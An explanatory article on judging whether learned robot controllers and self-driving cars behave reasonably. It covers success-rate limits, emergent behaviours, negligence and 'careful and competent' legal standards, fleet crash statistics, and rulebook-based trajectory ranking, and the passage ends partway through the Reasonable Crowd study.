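# Measuring Whether a Learned Robot Behaves Reasonably, and How People Certify and Supervise It

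## What is a learned robot controller, and why is its success rate not enough?

A robot controller, which researchers also call a policy, is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Engineers write some controllers by hand, as fixed movements or explicit rules. To make a learned controller, they train a neural network until its outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. Developers mostly judge a learned controller by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes its task. But a robot can finish its task and still act in ways that the people around it find careless, odd or dangerous. Much of the research on measuring such behavior, and on using the measurements to repair, approve and supervise machines, comes from self-driving vehicles. Robot arms, wheeled robots and humanoids raise the same problem, but they are less regulated and less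 tested.

### One cycle of sensing and acting

A controller runs in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors deliver a reading, the controller computes a command, the motors carry it out, the scene changes a little, and the loop repeats. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, writes the current form of such a controller as π(A | o). The observation o consists of camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints. A is a "chunk", a short list of future actions, and π is the controller, which assigns a probability to each possible chunk given o. A robot's trajectory is its path through a situation as a function of time, so two robots that pass through the same points at different speeds have different trajectories.

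Large models compute only a few times a second, which is too slow for smooth movement, so the robot carries out several actions from one chunk before the controller takes in a new image. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on simulated robot arms. The models' default settings ranged from 7 to 50 actions between observations. At the simulator's 20 actions per second, 50 actions last two and a half seconds, long enough for a person to stand up. Cutting the setting from 50 to 10 for π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, also raised its success rate on one standard set of tasks from 85.7% to 98.2%.

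### How a controller learns

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, usually by steering the robot remotely. The computer records each observation and the action the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the network until its actions are close to the recorded ones. This can take little data. For example, Kadam and Parsa describe a two-armed system that learned fine manipulation from 50 demonstrations.

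Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward, a number that the designer computes from what happened. For an arm that has to reach a point, the reward may simply be how close the arm is to that point. The robot makes many attempts, often in simulation, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward.

A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Developers then train it to output robot movements, so that its general knowledge (what a mug looks like, what "the desk by the window" means) carries over to physical control. The term dates from a 2023 model called RT-2. Most recent models have between three and seven billion parameters, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot operation. The robot part of the training is mostly imitation, though developers have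 begun to add reinforcement learning. Kadam and Parsa report on one such method, RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' corrections. Its developers tested it on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. In the hardest of these jobs, the robot did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often.

### What current models can do

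The leading robot controllers at the end of 2026 are general-purpose language models that operate a robot by writing code. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above every model designed for robots. On the hardest real-robot tasks of one benchmark, the top language model finishes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. But controllers are improving quickly. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025 and counts how many of their tasks the best controller can finish in at least four out of five attempts. That share rose from a quarter in August 2026 to 43% by late November.

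Dedicated models are also improving. 易 (2026) reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA's GR00T 2, which predicts the coming camera images along with the robot's actions, succeeded in 40% of attempts on 50 tasks new to the robot, and in 95% after five demonstrations of each. The humanoid maker Figure tested robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes they had never entered. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robots completed 56% of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) reported a full success rate of 27.3% in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest over 100 simulated household tasks. They used one vision-language-action model, plus GPT-6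 Astra for some of the tasks.

### What a success rate counts

The word "success" has a narrow meaning in these results. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a run is a full success if every goal condition holds, such as certain objects being in certain places. If the robot breaks a vase during the run, the result is unaffected unless a goal condition involves the vase. Figure's test was stricter. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the trials, lists the pass marks: all 13 to 15 toys put away, the towel folded and in its basket, and the pillow and the corner of the duvet in the top third of the bed. Figure gave no partial credit and failed any run in which a person had to step in for safety. Its success rate therefore reflects safety, but only to the extent that the person watching saw a reason to intervene.

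One weakness of a success rate is that it depends on the test. Ide and colleagues define success as S(m, c), the share of runs in which a model m succeeds under conditions c. Two models, X-VLA and π0.5, both succeeded in about 98% of runs on the standard tasks. In six of the ten tasks, the object to pick up had never changed position between runs. The researchers moved this object by 4 to 12 centimetres and, to make sure the task was still possible, kept only placements at which a separate model succeeded at least three times in four. X-VLA then succeeded in 22.1% of runs and π0.5 in 89.5%. Further training on a single task could widen the gap unnoticed. In one case, success at the moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7% while the standard score stayed at 100%. These results come from simulated arms. The dependence on conditions follows from the definition, so it also applies to a delivery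 robot or a humanoid, though the size of the effect may differ.

Researchers are building more varied tests, which can fix that weakness. The other weakness remains, because Y is still either one or zero. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, a paper from July 2026, notes that benchmarks for general-purpose robot controllers focus on performance in unfamiliar conditions rather than on repeatability, speed or safety.

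### Two runs with a cup of coffee

In an invented example, a wheeled robot with one arm has to carry an open mug of hot coffee to a desk eight metres away. Someone is reading in an armchair beside the direct route. A run succeeds if the mug is on the desk within a minute, upright and still nearly full.

In the first run, the robot drives straight ahead at one metre per second. It approaches the reader from behind, and the mug passes ten centimetres from their ear. Nothing spills, and the run takes eight seconds. In the second run, the robot lowers the mug, slows to half that speed and swings out to leave a metre between the coffee and the chair. The run takes about twenty seconds.

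Both runs score one. A developer who repeated each of them a hundred times would report a 100% success rate for both controllers, and if the test also rewarded speed, the first would score higher. Most people would accept the second run and object to the first, even though no accident happened, because the reader might have stretched or turned round. A person carrying hot coffee leaves room for such movements. Here, reasonable behaviour means behaviour that meets a stated standard in the circumstances. Competing candidates for that standard include legal tests, written rules and human judgement.

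### Intended and emergent behaviour

A robot can learn to behave as it did in the first run without anyone intending it. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for arriving quickly and for not spilling. Braking and turning make coffee slosh, so the robot earns the most reward by moving in a straight line at a steady speed, even though that line takes it right past the reader's ear.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, which introduces a method for finding situations that bring out a chosen behaviour, give the distinction its usual form. Intentional behaviours are those that the training objective explicitly optimises, such as the final distance between a robot's hand and its target. Emergent behaviours are regularities that the objective never specified. An arm whose reward depends only on distance may move smoothly towards some targets and jerkily towards others, because of the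 way its joints are built, chance in training or the structure of the network. (Other writers use "emergent" for abilities that go beyond what a model's training aimed at, such as arithmetic in a model that learned to predict words. That is a different matter.)

Zhou and colleagues found two examples in their own experiment. They used a simulated robot, modeled as a moving point, that had learned to cross an arena of irregular obstacles by imitating paths from a planning algorithm. They searched for the situations in which it stayed closest to a straight line, and found that it mostly passed obstacles on the left and steered very close to them. They traced the closeness to the demonstrations, in which a smoothing step had pulled the paths tight around the obstacles. They found no such source for the leftward habit. Because the network's design was symmetric and the habit reappeared in many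 independent searches, they attributed it to chance in generating the data or in training.

The first example is debatable, since the objective did tell the controller to copy those paths. But nobody wanted the paths to be so tight, and on a real robot with imprecise motors, that could lead to collisions. A success rate would not reveal either habit as long as the robot arrived.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that adding every desirable quality to the objective can work, because designers cannot foresee every behaviour and some aims conflict. They cite a 2018 crash in which an autonomous vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian, after the company had reportedly been working on making the ride smoother.

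### Success, safety, reasonableness and explainability

People discussing robot behaviour often confuse four properties. A run is successful if it meets the task's end conditions. It is safe if the risk of harm stays acceptably low throughout, whether or not harm occurs, and reasonable if it meets the chosen standard of conduct. It is explainable if people can find out what caused the robot's behaviour. A run can be successful without being safe, safe without being reasonable, and reasonable without being explainable.

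Success without safety is the easiest to picture. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, describes a warehouse robot on its way to a pallet at 1.2 metres per second. The distance it needs in order to stop is

d = vτ + v²/2a + margin,

where v is its speed, τ the delay before it reacts and a its braking power. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 20 centimetres, that comes to 0.95 metres. Something blocks the sensors' view, so that the robot has reliable evidence of only 0.8 metres of free floor. If it drives on regardless, Or, who heads a startup in this field, calls this a silent failure: a confident action, relevant to the task, that rests on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. Now suppose that nobody happened to be standing in the hidden part of the aisle. The robot reaches the pallet and the run counts as a success, but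 it was unsafe all the same.

It is easy to make a robot safe if it doesn't have to behave reasonably. If the coffee robot took eleven minutes to cross the room because it halted whenever the reader turned a page, the coffee would be too cold to scald anyone, but no sensible person would carry a drink that way.

A robot can also behave reasonably without observers knowing why. Suppose the robot passes the armchair on the left, at a generous distance that any observer would approve of. If its controller has the leftward habit that Zhou and colleagues found, and the chair happened to be on the right, the person reading in it may have had no influence on the path. The same controller might brush past somebody sitting on the other side. Observers would have to know what caused the path to tell whether the robot was avoiding the reader or just following its habit.

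A controller can be easy to explain and still behave unreasonably. A hand-written planner that always takes the shortest collision-free path is about as explainable as a controller can be, but if that path passes close to someone's ear, the robot will carry coffee along it every time.

### The engineer, the assessor and the operator

Three people have to act on this information, and they need different things from it.

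The engineer who debugs a controller decides whether an observed habit is a fault. If it is, the engineer can change the demonstrations, the reward, a setting such as the number of actions between observations, or a separate safeguard around the controller, depending on the cause. In the navigation experiment, better example paths might have fixed the tight steering, but the leftward habit had no such obvious fix. Many engineers now also work only indirectly with the network. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers upload data, have the company train its models further on its own computers, and run the result from the cloud. An engineer using such a service can study the demonstrations and the robot's recorded behaviour, but probably not much of the network's interior.

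The assessor who certifies a robot decides whether the evidence justifies its use in stated operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks and circumstances the approval would cover. The results of Ide and colleagues indicate that a robot's score with one arrangement of objects is little guide to its score with another. Success rates also cover only part of what a buyer or regulator would ask about. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, checked 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, response time and cost of integration, with a language model making most of the individual judgements. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* argues that each material change to the model, the hardware or the surroundings calls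 for new tests and a documented decision that the robot remains within its approved conditions.

The operator who supervises a working robot continually decides whether to let it continue or to step in. Stanford Law School says this takes information, time, training and the authority to intervene. Time is the hardest of these to supply. An engineer can spend a week studying one odd trajectory, but Or's warehouse robot travels 1.2 metres in a second, which is farther than it could reliably sense.

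## What does it mean for a machine to behave reasonably?

The main answers to this question differ on an ordinary traffic situation that Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put to 18 specialists in automated driving in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. A self-driving car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time if it keeps its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. The road has solid double yellow lines down the middle, which traffic in both directions must not cross. No safe passing zone is visible, but the oncoming lane is empty for the moment. The car can stay behind the cyclist, which will probably make the passenger late, or cross the lines and overtake.

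### The reasonable person

The oldest answer comes from the law of negligence, which courts use to decide who pays for accidental harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, define negligence as behaviour that falls short of the care someone of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. American courts have sometimes treated this as a comparison of costs. In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the court weighed the burden of taking a precaution (B) against the probability of an injury (P) and its gravity (L). On that test it is negligent to skip a precaution when

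B < P × L.

Here the precaution is to wait behind the cyclist. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay costs the passenger $2 and a head-on crash would cost $3 million. Overtaking is then negligent if the chance of a crash is above one in 1.5 million. No driver can estimate a chance that small. But American courts have a simpler test for driving. A driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse has automatically failed in their duty of care, so a court would normally find a person negligent if they crossed the lines and hit someone.

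Negligence law gives a definition of reasonable conduct that would cover both the manoeuvre and the coffee robot whose mug passed ten centimetres from a reader's ear. But if nobody gets hurt, there is nothing to sue over, so no court will apply that definition to either case.

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argued that the law treats machines more harshly than the people they replace. A person who injures someone is liable only if they acted unreasonably, but if a computer causes the same injury, its supplier is probably strictly liable and must pay however reasonably the computer behaved. Suppliers therefore face higher costs than human drivers do, even where automation would prevent accidents. Abbott proposed that courts apply the negligence test to the computer's act rather than its design, provided the supplier can show that the machine is safer than a reasonable person.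 The supplier would still pay any damages. The proposal covers any machine that works out for itself how to complete a task, so it could apply to household robots as well as cars.

Abbott then argues that once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done. A human driver who overtook the cyclist and hit someone would be liable if a computer would have waited, even if the driver had taken as much care as a human can. Eventually, courts would also judge computers by what other computers would have done.

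The whole scheme depends on its first step, in which the supplier shows that the machine is safer than a reasonable person over many journeys. This is hard to prove for a new machine.

### The computer driver and the handover

Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, an engineer, asked American legislatures in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) to create a legal category called the "computer driver". Under this legal fiction, a court treats the driving software as a driver who can be negligent, and the manufacturer is legally responsible for that negligence. Widen and Koopman drafted the statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024). The computer driver is negligent whenever a court or jury finds that it failed to match the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. Koopman stressed in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in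 Three Parts* (2023) that the standard is a reasonable driver and not an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Abbott wanted to use negligence law to encourage automation. Koopman and Widen want to use it mainly to give victims of everyday crashes a cheaper route to compensation than a product liability case, which depends on showing a defect in the product. They would keep product liability for its usual purposes. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argued that courts don't need a new statute to divide responsibility for crashes of partly automated cars, because existing product liability law already lets them do so when manufacturers have used marketing to win drivers' trust in those features.

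In the cyclist case, Koopman and Widen would have the car wait. They argue that computer drivers should obey traffic law, and that manufacturers who find a law too restrictive should lobby to change it. They cite Tesla's recall of cars that rolled through stop signs. But plenty of attentive, unimpaired people would overtake a slow cyclist on an empty road. Koopman and Widen's two requirements, that the car drive like a reasonable human and that it obey every rule, can therefore conflict.

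When a car hands control back to a person shortly before a crash, the manufacturer has a reason to blame that person, because in most American states an injured person's own carelessness reduces their compensation or rules it out. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) sets out four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and rules for when responsibility moves from machine to human. Under its handover rule, the human cannot legally be at fault during a fixed part of the takeover period. Suppose the car pulls out to pass the cyclist, meets a van and tells the passenger, who is reading notes for the meeting, to take the wheel. If they crash two seconds later, within that fixed part, the passenger bears none of the legal blame.

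The difficulty is deciding how long drivers should have to take over. A European standard for automated lane-keeping allows ten seconds. Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) raises the possibility that a reasonable driver could not always take over in that time, for example if the car had already created a situation nobody could recover from. A simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton supports this concern. Claims Journal (2017) reported that drivers in the experiment, travelling at 70 miles per hour, needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. A car at that speed covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. Drivers who had been busy with something else took longer to respond. The conditions were calm, so people might react faster in an emergency, though perhaps not better.

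In the supervisory mode, the person is supposed to watch the road all the time. Koopman would make responsibility depend on whether the driver's attention was effectively monitored and whether the person could reasonably have known to step in. This is meant to avoid a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Elish's term for a human who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a court sentenced the test driver to supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although investigators had found profound deficiencies in its safety culture.

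A robot arm on a bench can usually just stop, so it has less need for a handover rule. A car in the wrong lane cannot safely stop, and neither can a humanoid robot carrying a wardrobe down a staircase.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law judges human drivers by whether they are careful and competent, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) notes. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the phrase to machines by requiring a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary will use when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. UN Regulation No. 185, which is new and covers automated driving, sets much the same standard.

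No court or statute precisely defines careful and competent driving. When the government asked for a definition in 2025, most respondents listed behaviours. Officials sorted these into five themes and wrote ten draft principles, which the Department for Transport published in *Automated vehicles* in June 2026. The table groups the principles by theme and keeps their original numbers.

| Theme | Draft principles for self-driving vehicles |
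|---|---|
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code |
| Vehicle control | 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times |
| Hazard anticipation, perception and reaction | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively |
| Adaptability to road conditions | 4. Adapt to the road and the weather |
| Interaction with other road users | 5. Behave predictably; 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones; 8. Interact safely with emergency services |
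| Additional principles | 6. Improve road safety for all; 9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design; 10. Suit the territory where the vehicle operates |

An examiner can observe most of these. Two British agencies have adapted the framework used by driving examiners for assessing automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated vehicles with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner. But the draft does not rank the principles. In the cyclist case, principle 1 means that the car does not cross the lines. Principle 7 requires consideration for the cyclist, who may dislike being followed by a car for the next two miles. An assessor who thought that these principles conflicted would have to decide which mattered more.

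The government also commissioned research on what the public understands by the phrase. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, held separately for drivers and non-drivers. Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of casualty figures. They generally accepted the benchmark, but several found it unclear, and one driver called it "too vague and subjective to be a reliable benchmark". They also disagreed about how demanding it is. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did.

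Support grew when the researchers showed a graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average. This suggests that people were partly endorsing the graph. The researchers also acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative.

The draft omits several things that people had asked for:

- **A numerical target**, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Officials expect British deployments to be too small for statistically meaningful results in the short to medium term. They also see no fair benchmark for different kinds of road, and collision figures arrive only after approval.
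- **The handover to a human.** The principles concern whether the vehicle can drive itself, and the government plans to deal with the handover in other parts of the regulations. This is the very period that Widen and Koopman's rule is about.
- **Cyber resilience and explainability.** The government considers both better dealt with elsewhere.

The last omission is the most contested. The Department for Transport (2026) summarised 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence in a companion document. About a quarter of those who answered the relevant question objected to the planned exclusions, mostly because they wanted a principle on cyber resilience, explainability or both. Supporters of explainability argued that people cannot trust a vehicle without knowing why it behaved as it did. The government's own workshops offer some support for this view. Participants expected "common sense" and "intuition"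 of a good driver, and the researchers concluded that developers may have to show how a vehicle interprets a scene and chooses its response.

Ministers promised in the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) that the vehicles would meet a higher standard than the average human driver, and set a deadline of 9 September for comments. The day after the deadline, the industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a strong and sensible foundation in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) followed in October, with chapters on road danger, accessibility and emergency services. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, welcomed the committee's call for more local control in *London is the big test for driverless cars*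 (2026). Wolmar also described overtaking a test car in London that was not endangering anyone but was hardly driving competently. It had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to tell whether a car that was parking was in its way.

The government does not appear to have published its response by early December 2026. The minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final text will come before it in 2027. The wider regulations should be in place in the second half of that year.

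### Behaviour that tracks human reasons

Another definition comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics feared that such weapons could kill unlawfully without anyone being responsible, and demanded "meaningful human control" over them. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven developed this phrase into a theory. One of its conditions, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Suryana and colleagues apply this condition to driving. They use "reasons" to mean considerations that justify an action, not whatever motivates somebody. Examples are the cyclist's safety, the passenger's appointment, and the danger that led the authorities to paint the lines.

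A single run therefore cannot show whether a controller meets the condition. An engineer would have to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes with them. The car should stay back if a van appears in the oncoming lane, and leave more room if the cyclist starts to wobble. A car that overtakes in the same way regardless is not tracking reasons, even if no harm results. Neither is the coffee robot if only a habit of moving left keeps it clear of the armchair. This definition covers harmless behaviour that would never reach a court. It also works for robot arms and humanoids, since it doesn't depend on a highway code.

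Suryana and colleagues sorted the specialists' answers into 13 categories of reasons, from ethical norms down to moment-by-moment control. The specialists consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. The resulting framework lets a car depart from a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would defeat something more important. It would allow the car to cross the double lines if it can do so safely and has a good enough justification, but Koopman and Widen would forbid it.

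The weak point is deciding whose reasons should win. The study relied on 18 people, 12 of them academics, recruited through the researchers' own networks and by referral. Their ranking is informed opinion, and cyclists might rank things differently. Suryana and colleagues also point out a difference of scale. A human driver can weigh each case as it comes, including whether to cross a double line, while a developer has to fix the trade-off for every vehicle at once, which turns an exception that seems sensible for one driver into a general policy.

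Other researchers define reasonable behaviour as what a crowd of people would approve of, or as following commonsense rules that a program can check. Both definitions are easier to quantify.

### One act or the whole fleet

All these definitions judge one manoeuvre at a time, but manufacturers usually defend their vehicles with overall crash statistics. The robotaxi company Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. In 2017, a German ethics commission had proposed a corresponding standard called "positive risk balance", under which automated driving is acceptable only if it causes less harm than human driving. Some go further and argue that even a 10% improvement is a reason to deploy the vehicles quickly, because more people die with every year of delay.

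Koopman and Widen accept the positive balance as a necessary condition but argue that it is not sufficient, beginning with the difficulty of measuring it. The United States has about one road death per 74 million miles driven, and Britain one per 192 million. Human drivers would therefore be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, so that distance was enough to detect a drop in injuries but not in deaths. More driving will help, although new software may behave differently from the version that drove the earlier miles.

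A fair comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads in similar cars. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. New cars have safety equipment that many older ones lack, which can hide the effect of the automation itself. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. Their cars still seemed much safer than the average American car.

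Even a perfect measurement of total harm would not show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Goodall imagines a vehicle that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. Few people would accept either simply because the total had fallen. Courts also don't offset one act against another. Koopman and Widen point out that having saved a thousand lives does not excuse a homicide.

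Finally, every car in a fleet runs the same software. Human errors are mostly independent, but a bad update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause hundreds of cars to fail at once. Respondents to the British call for evidence were similarly concerned that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

Defenders of the statistical standard can reply that a safer machine may still make mistakes that no human would. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress about a self-driving car that ran into a stopped bus. An attentive driver would almost never do that, but even attentive drivers make mistakes that computers avoid. If every act has to meet the human standard, regulators could reject a fleet that would have halved the number of deaths. The Department for Transport accepts part of this argument. It expects automated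 vehicles to sometimes behave differently from people, and considers zero collisions unrealistic.

The two standards are compatible on compensation but conflict on approval. Under the computer-driver rule, the manufacturer pays for the damaged bus but the fleet stays on the road, and if the fleet really is safer, the manufacturer will have fewer crashes to pay for. Koopman and Widen want negligent acts to be extremely rare as well as less harm overall, so they would not approve a very safe fleet with one persistent fault that human drivers don't have. Keeping that fleet off the road is easy to defend if the manufacturer could fix the fault at reasonable cost. It is much harder to defend if nobody knows how to fix it, because the alternative is human drivers who kill more people.

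A standard that judges single acts can also miss danger that shows up only in crash totals. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi fleet that suffers twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, with the driver behind at fault every time. They want companies to count all crashes, including those legally someone else's fault. This is a problem for the British draft, which rests on the assumption that vehicles behaving like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer overall. The government plans to check this assumption every year once the vehicles are in use. techUK, a trade association, warned that comparisons with ordinary accident statistics will be largely ineffective until automated vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones.

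The statistical standard is even harder to apply to robots that don't operate on roads. Governments count road deaths and estimate the miles driven, but there is no comparable figure for how often carrying a cup of coffee leads to a scald. Until someone collects such data, assessors will have to judge household robots mainly by their individual acts.

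## Can written rules reproduce people's judgement of reasonable behaviour?

The ten draft principles for British self-driving vehicles are unranked, and they include no way to calculate how far a manoeuvre falls short of each one. A computer needs both scores and priorities to rank one trajectory above another. In 2019, engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, published a format for rules that supplies both. Other researchers have since found that rankings made this way agree with human annotators' choices in about four cases out of five.

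### Rules as violation scores

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function r that gives each trajectory x a violation score r(x) ≥ 0. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. The trajectory x includes the movements of everyone in the scene, because a car's path alone does not show how close it came to a pedestrian.

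The scoring formula affects how far a car limits a violation it cannot avoid. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the simplest formula gives 1 to any trajectory that exceeds the limit and 0 to the rest. Under that formula, a car that has to speed up briefly gains nothing by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. For a collision with a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that braking lowers the score even when the car can no longer avoid the collision. They do not rule out any trajectory completely, because sometimes all the options are terrible and the car still has to take one.

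A rule in this sense can cover passengers' comfort, route length or local driving customs as well as the law. Engineers can write its formula by hand or fit it to data.

### Ranking two trajectories

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority. The order is a pre-order, so if rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 2, and rule 2 at least as high as rule 3, then rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 3. For any two rules, either one outranks the other, they rank equally, or they are incomparable, meaning that the rulebook leaves open which matters more. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules.

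The priorities and the scores together rank the trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, wherever x does worse, it does better on a more important rule. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues proved that this ranking of trajectories is a pre-order, so it cannot contain a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A.

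Suppose a car on a two-way street is passing a slow-moving bus on its right. One rule forbids driving on the wrong side of the road. A lower-priority rule requires a gap of at least one metre from any vehicle on the right. The wrong-side score is the car's distance over the centre line in metres, multiplied by the number of seconds it spends there. The clearance score is how far the gap falls short of one metre, in metres.

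| Trajectory | What the car does | Wrong-side score (higher priority) | Clearance score (lower priority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays on its own side and passes 10 cm from the bus | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | Drifts 20 cm over the line for one second and passes 1 m from the bus | 0.2 | 0 |

A does worse than B on clearance but better on the more important wrong-side rule, so A is at least as good as B. A is strictly better because B does not do better on any rule above the wrong-side rule. This holds even if the oncoming lane is empty. The sizes of the scores make no difference, so A would still be better if B had crossed the line by only a centimetre.

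Now suppose that the car drives between two lorries, and that the rules for clearance on the left and on the right are incomparable. Trajectory C leaves 30 cm on the right and 1.1 m on the left, so it scores 0.7 and 0. Trajectory D leaves 60 cm and 80 cm, so it scores 0.4 and 0.2. C is worse on the right, D is worse on the left, and no higher rule separates them, so the rulebook does not determine which is better. To get an answer, an engineer can rank one side above the other, or give the two rules equal rank and merge them, for example by adding their scores. D is then better, because its total is 0.6 and C's is 0.7.

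Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter to the public and leave manufacturers to settle the rest. A small change in priorities can alter what the car does. When passing a stationary vehicle, nuTonomy's test car squeezed past within its lane if lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary when the order was reversed.

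In another test, about blame, the engineers made the car's planning software register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With its braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. Under a single rule against collisions, the planned path swerved into the oncoming lane and hit the vehicle there, because swerving left more room to brake. The engineers then added a higher-priority rule against collisions that would be the car's fault. The new path stayed in lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving against the traffic.

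Censi and colleagues want national regulations, developed after public debate, to settle non-technical questions such as whether avoiding fault should outweigh having a less severe collision. The company's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, but the engineers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Ranking 200 rules pair by pair would require 19,900 comparisons, although sorting them into about a dozen ranked groups would reduce the work.

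A rulebook that ranks progress near the bottom would make the car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines wait, which is also Koopman and Widen's answer. But the same rulebook would let the car cross the lines to avoid a crash.

### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested how well such a ranking matches people's judgement. Most of them worked at Motional, a self-driving car company. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and made videos of 576 trajectories through them. Sixty-five annotators, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, watched two videos of the same scenario at a time and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. All reported having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, and all had passed a test on easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24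 per pair.

Experts wrote 14 rules and ranked them without seeing the annotators' choices. They put avoiding collisions with pedestrians first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road. Keeping clear of pedestrians, giving way, driving on the correct side and keeping clear of other vehicles ranked lower, and the speed limit was near the bottom. The trajectories, which were not meant as examples of good driving, broke four rules on average. Only about 4% broke none, so annotators usually had to choose between two imperfect trajectories.

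The researchers measured agreement on each pair as

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of annotators who preferred the first and the second trajectory. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous choice gives 1. If ten out of 14 people pick the same video, a is 6/14, or 0.43. In 763 of the pairs a was above 0.8, which means that more than nine in ten annotators agreed. In 180 pairs it was 0.2 or less, so the majority was 60% at most.

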